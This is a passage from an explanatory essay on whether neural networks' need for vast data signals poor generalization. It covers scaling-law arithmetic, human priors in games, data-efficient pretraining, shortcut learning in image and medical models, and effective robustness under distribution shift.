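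The maximum-margin classifier, a standard algorithm, can learn any rule of this kind on 100 binary digits exactly from at most 202 well-chosen examples. Someone who knows both the rule and the algorithm has to choose them, and a different algorithm might learn little from the same set.

The theorems of György and colleagues support the conclusion that random examples are a very inefficient way to learn a rule with no exceptions. This holds for every learner, so it is not a special weakness of neural networks. György and colleagues go further than their theorems when they conclude that developers who want reliable reasoning should stop aiming for good average performance. Still, errors that are negligible in training can matter in use. For example, two random 50-digit numbers are almost never equal, but a program that checks whether a payment covers a bill often compares equal numbers.

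György and colleagues also report an experiment in which the form of the training data mattered. Earlier work had shown that a network trained on logic puzzles from one generator could be nearly perfect on new puzzles from that generator and still fail on puzzles from another, though both generators covered the whole range of puzzles. György and colleagues trained a network on puzzles with the reasoning steps written out, and it got every test puzzle from the first generator right and 99.9% of those from the second. This is not exact learning, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that networks are bound to fail when the test puzzles come from a different generator.

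### When transfer has a guarantee

Aaronson and colleagues looked for conditions under which a learner is sure to succeed on a new distribution. They call a rule sparse if it depends on only a few of the available features, such as a few of the pixels in an image. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. Then the number of examples that is enough is proportional to:

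(d + k × log n) ÷ ε

There is also a logarithmic factor, and d is the VC dimension of the rules once the choice of k features is fixed. The second term in the numerator accounts for having to find the right features. It grows slowly with the number of available features, only doubling when that number goes from a thousand to a million.

After that many examples, with high probability, any sparse rule that fits the training data perfectly will have an error of at most ε on the training distribution and on many others. These other distributions must match the training distribution on all the features that either the true rule or the learned rule uses, including how those features occur together, but they can differ in any other way. If the match is only partial, a version of the theorem still holds but needs more examples.

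The condition on the learned rule is essential. Suppose the learner of cats and dogs has found the rule "cat if the animal looks like a cat and the pixel is red, or looks like a dog and the pixel is not red". This rule fits the training photographs perfectly, because the pixel is red in all of them, and is wrong about every animal when the pixel is yellow. The theorem still applies to this rule, but only for photographs with the red pixel. Training on more photographs with the red pixel would never reveal the flaw. A learner that considered only single-feature rules would avoid this rule, provided that "looks like a cat" was one of its features.

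Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on census data. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. They varied a penalty to control how many of the 711 columns of data the model used. With about 100 columns, accuracy was 87.5% on Californians the model had not seen and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% on the Californians but only 77.3% on the Texans. Both models had trained on the same amount of data and scored almost the same on Californians, so nobody could have used either figure to predict which model would transfer. A model with eight columns reached 81.7% in Texas, so using as few columns as possible did not give the best result either. The experiment shows an association and does not test the theorem, because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

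### Four combinations of efficiency and robustness

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, make a theoretical case that needing vast data is a sign of poor generalization. Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces. To follow a curve, such a network needs data to find where the joints between the pieces should go. Halving the width of the pieces cuts the error to about a quarter, but the number of pieces required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Beyond the last joint, the final piece continues in a straight line, so the network stops following the curve. The straight pieces therefore cause both the need for data and the failure outside the training range.

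Rocha and colleagues trained a network of twelve units on the curve y = x². As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error inside the training range fell from about 0.4 to 0.05, mostly because the joints between the network's line segments were better placed. The extra points could not help much outside that range, where the network continues in a straight line. If the training range ends at x = 3, even a network with the right value and slope there would predict 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

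The same curve can illustrate all four combinations of efficiency and robustness. In the table, a learner is robust if it stays accurate far outside its training range.

| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficient** | A learner that considers only quadratic curves and solves for the coefficients. Three points give it y = x² exactly, for every x. | A learner that considers only straight lines. Two points, at x = 1 and x = 1.1, keep its error below 0.003 between them, but at x = 10 it predicts 19.9. |
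| **Not efficient** | A learner that considers only quadratic curves but adjusts its coefficients by a tiny step after each example. It may need a million examples, and it ends up with y = x² to any precision one likes. | The network of straight pieces. It still has an error of about 0.05 after 150 points, and it continues in a straight line beyond them. |

Since all four kinds of learner exist, no theorem can show that a learner generalizes poorly just because it needs a lot of data. But inductive bias can cause both problems. The learner that solves for a quadratic has a bias that suits the curve, while the network is biased toward straight pieces, which is why it needs more points and fails beyond their range. This mismatch depends on the task as well as the network. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof that networks of this type extrapolate correctly when the true function is a straight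 line and the training data are varied enough.

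## Does the gap with humans reflect missing prior knowledge or a weaker way of learning?

A person may master a new game in minutes because of what they already know or because of how they learn. The difference matters because developers can give a network knowledge by pretraining it. If people learn quickly mainly because they start with better priors, the gap applies to networks that start from random weights and is little evidence of how well a network generalizes after pretraining. If people would learn faster even from the same starting point, pretraining does not fix the underlying weakness, which might also make networks generalize poorly.

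### Taking away the head start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge by making it useless. They built a small game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They then made new versions, mostly by redrawing the graphics, with the same layout and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The players weren't told the goal and had up to 30 minutes.

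| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects became plain colored blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked like dangers | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space looked solid, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
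| Objects became plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All information about objects, their meaning, usable surfaces and similarity was hidden | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. The researchers more than doubled the pay because so many players gave up, so 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

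To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar disguises. Most of the disguises made no significant difference to the agent, which had no knowledge of keys or ladders to begin with. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so has a built-in assumption that similar things look alike.

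Prior knowledge therefore explains much of human speed, but probably not the whole gap. In a preliminary experiment with the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. The disguise narrowed the gap from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding everything slowed people elevenfold here, as it did in the larger game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions as they would. The remaining gap could come from better learning or from knowledge people still had, such as that arrow keys move the figure, that things fall and that games have goals.

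Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues had 30 people play a game that showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. So some of the human advantage in unfamiliar situations depends on those situations resembling the world in which people acquired their prior knowledge.

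### What evolution and the senses could supply

Evolution is one possible source of the head start. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay objects that the human genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. It puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome is only 0.75 gigabytes if each of its three billion letters is counted as two bits. The essay suggests that evolution instead found good settings and loss functions for learning, and that the learning happens within a lifetime.

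The size of the genome rules out a vast store of inherited knowledge, but a strong inductive bias takes up little space. For example, one line of code can restrict a learner to quadratic curves. The convolutional design of Dubey and colleagues' agent is another compact bias. A genome could specify many such biases. They would be priors, because they precede experience, but also part of a way of learning, because they affect what the learner infers from experience. For a pretrained model, the crucial question is whether enough data can substitute for such biases.

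The other possible source of prior knowledge is what a child sees, hears and touches. A toddler who learns the word "cup" has already handled cups, whereas a language model trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from other words. Whether a child's senses provide more data than a model gets depends on how the data is counted. The human retina sends roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 2 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake by age 12. At about four bits of information per token, the 32 trillion tokens of the DeepSeek-V4 corpus contain about 1.3 × 10^14 bits, a fifteenth as much. But the Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would be hundreds or thousands of times less than the corpus. Much of what the eye sends is repetition, and there is no agreed way to convert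 it into tokens.

The essay's better argument is that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If people learned quickly because of the amount of sensory data they receive, blindness should slow all learning, since vision supplies most of that data. The argument doesn't rule out a contribution from the remaining senses, or from acting on the world and seeing what happens. The essay also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than hearing people. It gives no evidence for this, and a deaf child in a signing family can take in a full language by sight.

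Training small models on pictures as well as text has so far not helped much. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two baseline models trained on text and captioned images scored 54.7 and 55.8 on language tasks. A model with the GPT-2 design trained on text alone scored 55.4, and the best text-only baseline scored 63.0. This is only weak evidence against the sensory explanation, because captioned images are a poor imitation of a child's experience.

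### When both learners have a background

A fairer comparison is between an educated person and a pretrained model. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet developers hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading guides for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. It adds that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive and that, even counting 16 years of physical experience, this is 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

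These are the strongest arguments for a difference in learning, because missing prior knowledge can't easily explain them. But developers may use more data than a model needs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model with 3 billion weights further training in mathematics. Eight copies, each trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests when the researchers combined their predictions. One copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The usual method therefore used over 17 times as much data as this skill required.

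Network size also complicates the driving example. The network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer, so it is far smaller than a frontier language model, and small networks need more data. Someone who thinks the difference lies in learning could reply that no general learning method now known would produce a competent driver from 16 years' worth of varied video, games and books followed by 20 hours at the wheel, even on as large a computer as you like. If one could, companies would presumably have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. This is plausible, but nobody has done the experiment at full scale. A failure also wouldn't show whether the system needed a new algorithm, a larger network or more computation for each hour of experience.

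In games, a different way of learning has closed part of the gap without any human knowledge. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, starts from random weights and learns a model of each game, which it uses to try out moves before making them. After about two hours of play, it beat the human reference score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did not beat the human score in Frostbite, the game in which DQN had done so badly. Many of the games where people stayed ahead require long exploration with few rewards, and prior knowledge, such as what a key is for, helps with that exploration.

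### Would a larger network be enough?

People might also learn from less data simply because their brains are large. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay compares about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, with roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. It then uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, to argue that size cannot account for the gap. The formula comes from the 2022 paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a language model called Chinchilla:

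L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text from the same source, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data.

The computation that training takes is proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, the best choice of N is the one at which making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller no longer changes the loss. That is the case when:

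α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, so together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. To reach the same loss with a smaller dataset, D′, it needs B/D′^β to equal that sum, which gives:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the answer is about 8.5, which the essay rounds to 10. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give about 7.1. Going from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion would reduce the training data needed by a factor of only about 4. People need tens of thousands of times fewer words than frontier models, so the essay concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

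If the formula holds, increasing model size alone cannot close the gap, though how much data it saves depends on the starting point. Developers often train small models on far more data than is optimal because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on 2,000 tokens per weight, where the optimum is about 20, the corrected formula implies that an infinitely large model could match its performance with about 180 times less data, which is still far too small a reduction to close the gap.

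It is less certain that the Chinchilla formula holds for anything like a brain. A person who has heard 200 million words has about two millionths of a word per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly for the five runs with the least data per weight, which all had less than 0.4 tokens per weight and unusually high losses. The essay says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, but a different formula might. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other, and in most of its tests this formula predicts the loss of larger runs better than Chinchilla's.

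The constants also depend on the training method. On a fixed set of 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues found that with standard training a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted. They then raised weight decay, which works much like a penalty on large weights. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, with an exponent of about 1.02 for size instead of Chinchilla's 0.34. The scaling argument therefore shows that enlarging models trained in the usual way won't make them as efficient as people, but not what another method would achieve. L also measures loss on text from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't directly measure how well models handle unfamiliar cases.

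### How far better training has closed the gap

Until recently, developers had little reason to economize on data because more text was usually available. Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with little text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, roughly the number of words a person hears and reads by age 18, by the podcast's estimate. Their baseline could already train on the same text repeatedly, which helps at first but eventually leads to overfitting. They added stronger weight decay and ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Five networks with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to infinitely many networks of infinite size raises this multiple to 5.17.

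*NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026) claims a larger saving. It reports that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion. Even if this holds up, a tenfold saving removes only one of the four or five factors of ten between how much data people learn from and how much frontier models use. Kim and colleagues' scaling laws also predict that the advantage of their methods stays about the same as the dataset grows.

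Another method has a model write additional training text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, found pairs of related documents in a collection of 10 billion tokens and trained a model to write the second from the first. They used it to generate 75 billion tokens of new text. A fresh model trained on both the original and the generated text scored 2.3 points higher on question-answering tests than one trained only on repeats of the original. A model with 20 times more real text gained 5.5 points, so the method achieved 42% of that benefit. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, the method is equivalent to having about 3.5 times more real text. About 15% of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones.

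Generalization to new tests improved along with data efficiency. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone, then ran three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, on which their best ensemble beat the best baseline model by about 9%. But the ensemble also had a lower loss, so the result doesn't show that it generalizes better than a model that reached the same loss by training on more data.

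The 2025 BabyLM competition shows more clearly what networks can and cannot learn from a child's amount of text. The main category still limited models to 100 million words, but they could now read them at most ten times. According to Charpentier and colleagues, no new entry in that category beat the previous year's winning design. Some models judged grammar about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but on basic knowledge of the world they were barely better than guessing. One test asked for the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed", so models could not rely on memorized answers. Scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise, perhaps because the models had started to learn a general rule.

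The organizers also looked into replacing fine-tuning on some tests with zero-shot prompting, in which a model gets the task without any worked examples. They concluded that the models had trained on too little text to develop robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the network components needed for this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Networks trained by present methods may therefore need far more language than a child hears before they can learn anything quickly. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that extra data only teaches them more narrow regularities.

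## Why do networks learn shortcuts, and does more data remove them?

A network can have enough data to score well on a test and still have learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a shortcut, unlike a memorized answer, also works on new cases from the same source, so it can be detected only when the source changes.

One example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when position no longer predicted the answer, it did no better than guessing. Shape, position and size all separated stars from moons in training, so the data didn't show which feature the researchers intended the network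 to use. A convolutional network would have avoided this particular shortcut, because its design makes position harder to use.

### Texture and hospitals

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the images to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

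One reason is that texture alone is nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines, had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. The researchers then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removed the original texture but mostly kept the shape. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. The design can therefore learn to rely on shape, but training on the original photographs did little to encourage this.

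Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force networks to choose between conflicting cues. They suppressed shape, texture and color separately and found that these networks rely mainly on local shape, though modern designs and training methods substantially reduce this reliance. Whether the older networks relied more on texture or on local shape, they depended heavily on local detail.

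In the other case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

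Much of the higher score came from telling the two institutions apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking X-rays by institution alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each institution separately, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A network trained to identify the institution did so correctly for over 99.9% of X-rays from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the institution.

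Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia detectors use such clues by assembling five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how many of those cases came from each institution.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
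| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When an X-ray's origin gave no information about pneumonia, the network did about equally well on X-rays from the training hospitals and from Indiana. The more informative the origin was, the better the network scored on X-rays from the training hospitals, but the extra accuracy did not carry over to Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, and the difference between 0.641 and 0.732 could be partly chance. But all five training sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the pattern.

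### When the shortcut is the best rule available

Suppose a network can use two features of each X-ray to make a diagnosis. The core feature is a shadow on the lung, which indicates the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The other is an incidental mark left by the scanner, which indicates the right diagnosis 95% of the time. Half the patients are ill, and the two features are independent given the diagnosis.

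The mark is right and the shadow wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all X-rays, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The best possible predictor therefore follows the mark whenever the two conflict, and it is right 95% of the time. At a hospital where the correlation reverses, so that the mark is right only 5% of the time, the network's accuracy falls to 5%. Unlimited data from the original source would not help, because the network already has the best rule for that source. In terms of the Ben-David bound, the source error is already as low as it can go, and more source data would not change the divergence.

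Adding an equal number of X-rays from a source where the mark is right only half the time lowers the mark's reliability across the combined data to (95 + 50) ÷ 2 = 72.5%. The mark is now right and the shadow wrong in 7.25% of cases, while the reverse holds in 24.75%, so the best predictor follows the shadow. It is 90% accurate on any source where the shadow stays that reliable. The best predictor switches to the shadow once the new source makes up more than a ninth of the total, whereas more X-rays from the original source would not cause the switch. But accuracy on the original source drops from 95% to 90%, so a test set from that source would make the more robust network look worse.

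*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case of this kind, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks reflect the surgeons' judgment, which may draw on information that is not in the image, so the best predictor on such data has to use them. But the marks would be missing if the network examined patients before a doctor did.

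The remedy in the example depends on the network being unable to tell the two sources apart. If it can, the best rule is to follow the mark in X-rays that look like they came from the original source and the shadow in the rest. This may be why mixing data did little to reduce reliance on texture. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that ResNet-50 chose the shape 81.4% of the time after training on repainted pictures alone, but only 34.7% after training on both those pictures and the original photographs. A repainted picture is easy to distinguish from a photograph, so the network could have kept a texture rule for photographs.

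### When the training data do not favor the shortcut

Several rules often fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new cases from the same source. More data from that source cannot distinguish between these models, just as more photographs with a red corner pixel could not reveal that a model's rule depended on the pixel.

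To detect such ties, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on these images. If the data had pushed every network toward the same shortcut, they should all have done about equally badly on the pixelated images.

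They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger image collection. Average accuracy on pixelated images rose to 55.5%. On images with altered contrast, average accuracy was 46.2%, with a standard deviation across copies of 1.9 points, about 20 times that on the standard test. More data and a larger network made the copies much more robust, but each copy's robustness still depended partly on chance differences in training.

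When several rules fit the training data, networks also tend to learn the ones that use simpler features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, every image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The 0 always came with a car and the 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the images did not change their accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. Yet one of the four designs reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

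The training objective contributes to shortcut learning. If the digit alone brings the loss close to zero, learning about vehicles would barely lower it further. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) note that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple predictor, and that a modified loss can force them to use all the available information.

The failure in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments is harder to blame on the data. They gave networks one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several complex ones that were always right. The networks followed the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and scored 100%. The original data were therefore sufficient and favored the better rule, but the networks still learned the worse one. This is a weakness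 in how the networks learn, which is consistent with the deficit view.

It is unclear how common this is outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues tried many training settings without success, but they note that others might work. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. A preference for simplicity is also part of Wilson's explanation of why large networks generalize at all, so removing it could do more harm than good.

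### Features that networks learn but hardly use

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. In an image classifier, the earlier layers extract features from a picture, and the last layer scores each possible label with a weighted sum of those features. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

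One of their tests, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 birds in the training set are on the wrong background. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds and three other datasets before and after retraining. The worst group is the combination of label and incidental feature on which the network was least accurate, such as waterbirds on land.

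| Task | Incidental feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Which social groups it mentions | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

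As in the X-ray example, making a model more robust lowers its average performance, because the shortcut works for the common groups and they count most in the average.

In a harder version of the bird test, every training picture had the matching background, and the network scored 38.4% on its worst group. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained on gray backgrounds. It had learned to recognize the birds even though the background alone was enough to classify every training picture. Earlier training on ImageNet may have supplied some of this ability, but they found similar results on other images without such pretraining.

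They also revisited the digits and vehicles. With a perfect correlation between the two, they could not accurately recover the vehicle from the network's features. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, they could recover it almost as well as from a network trained on vehicles alone. Shah and colleagues had tested only the perfect correlation, which is probably rare in real data.

Retraining the last layer does not always work well. Retraining it on repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 21.4% to only 34.0%, while training the whole network on them produced 81.4%. Last-layer retraining also needs balanced examples, which normally means someone has already identified the shortcut, although Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later version that avoids this requirement.

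### Shortcuts in current models

All these networks are small by today's standards. Recent models that handle both images and text have trained on far more data, yet they still rely on shortcuts, such as answering from what is usually true of an object instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes tests with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. Models counted the altered parts correctly only 17.05% of the time, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the unaltered object.

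*CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 16 models, which scored 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people got nearly all of both right. The models had the visual evidence but underused it, much like the bird classifier. Directing their attention to the relevant part of the image moved their answers toward what it showed, and letting them reason first also made them rely more on the image. The images were synthetic because natural pairs that differ only in a count are very hard to find. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a gap outside counting too, of 42 points between real and altered images on questions about the spatial relation of objects.

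Medical models still have a version of the problem that Zech and colleagues found. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered multiple-choice questions that should be impossible to answer without the accompanying image. It scored 66.28% with the image and 37.71% without it, while guessing would give 20%. Without the image, it may have relied on how common different diagnoses are or remembered some of the questions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model given only the text of the questions outscored two systems that were also given the X-ray, by 4.6 and 10.1 points. The text-only model answered yes to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present. Three other systems given the X-ray did better than the text-only model.

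Text-only models learn shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, although it did not test models trained to reason step by step. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which language models given arithmetic in unfamiliar symbols relied on learned associations instead of abstract reasoning.

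Added data can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts that the data doesn't cover. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading correlations that affect current models, and the researchers tested 15 of them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved results on correlations that the examples had not covered, but overall performance fell. None of these studies varied the amount of pretraining data, so they show that shortcuts persist at today's scale but not whether shortcuts have become less common.

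### A shortage of data or the wrong data

Shortcuts partly support the deficit view, because a network can score well on a test by using a rule that fails elsewhere. They also support a limited version of the ceiling claim, that no amount of added data removes this weakness if the data repeat the same misleading correlation. But the deficit view also says that the weakness and the need for vast data have a common cause, and the evidence supports that much less.

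In the X-ray example, a perfectly efficient learner would also follow the scanner mark, and would find it after fewer examples. Simple features are often quick to learn, so a network that takes a shortcut may need less data to reach a given test score than one that learns the intended rule. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in wall color, but researchers found that they were smelling the paint. A radiologist would ignore the scanner mark because she knows what causes pneumonia, and the labels alone do not supply that knowledge.

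Shortcuts are therefore a real deficit, but they result from the composition of the data and the training objective at least as much as from the quantity of data. Simplicity bias is also a weakness in learning itself, though a few exceptions to the shortcut in the training data can be enough for a network to learn the feature it would otherwise miss. The cost view still faces a practical difficulty, because developers can buy the right variety of data only if they know what to vary. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients with 100% accuracy. They noticed only after looking through the images that the two departments used different scanners, one of which stored its pictures with the colors inverted.

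Data from more hospitals would not expose every shortcut either. Zech and colleagues warn that a network meant to detect a collapsed lung may learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Because this treatment is standard, a network that relies on the tube could do well at many new hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs that have not yet been treated. To correct this, developers would need X-rays taken before the tube went in.

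## Are learners that need less data also more robust on unfamiliar data?

If needing a lot of data is a sign of poor generalization, learners that need less should do better on unfamiliar cases. Researchers have tested this with image classifiers, fairly small language models and children. The comparison is fair only between learners that score equally on familiar cases, because a model that is better at a task usually does better on unfamiliar cases too.

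### Measuring robustness at equal accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of two classifiers. Classifier A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted test, but it drops 14 points and A drops only 5. To separate robustness from general skill, they define a model's effective robustness as:

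accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Here β is the shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a line to the results of many ordinary models. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test get 70% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% get 81%. Then A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −5.

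In one experiment, researchers trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's training photographs. They tested the networks on the original ImageNet test set and on a shifted test, ImageNetV2, which reproduces that set with new photographs. Networks trained on less data scored lower on both tests, but their effective robustness did not change.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern for many other shifts. One of its plots compares models' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with their accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set made in much the same way. Each dot is one model, with its CIFAR-10 accuracy on the horizontal axis and its CIFAR-10.2 accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that did equally well on both would lie on the diagonal, but the models lie below it, close to a straight line that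 accounts for 99% of the variation between them. Models trained on 500 images (1% of the training set) are on the same line as models trained on 40,000 (80%), but lower down.

Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a picture by copying the labels of the most similar training pictures, much like Chollet's lookup table, also fall on the line. Suppose such a classifier needs 50,000 images to reach a score that a convolutional network reaches with 500. Their dots would coincide, so they would do equally well on the new pictures even though one needed 100 times the data. For this shift, needing more data doesn't indicate poorer generalization at a given score, as the cost view predicts.

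A defender of the deficit view could reply that every learner on the plot has the same weakness. People do about equally well on the two sets, so they would be above the line. The shift is also mild, since both sets have the same categories and similar pictures.

### Why the line appears and when it breaks

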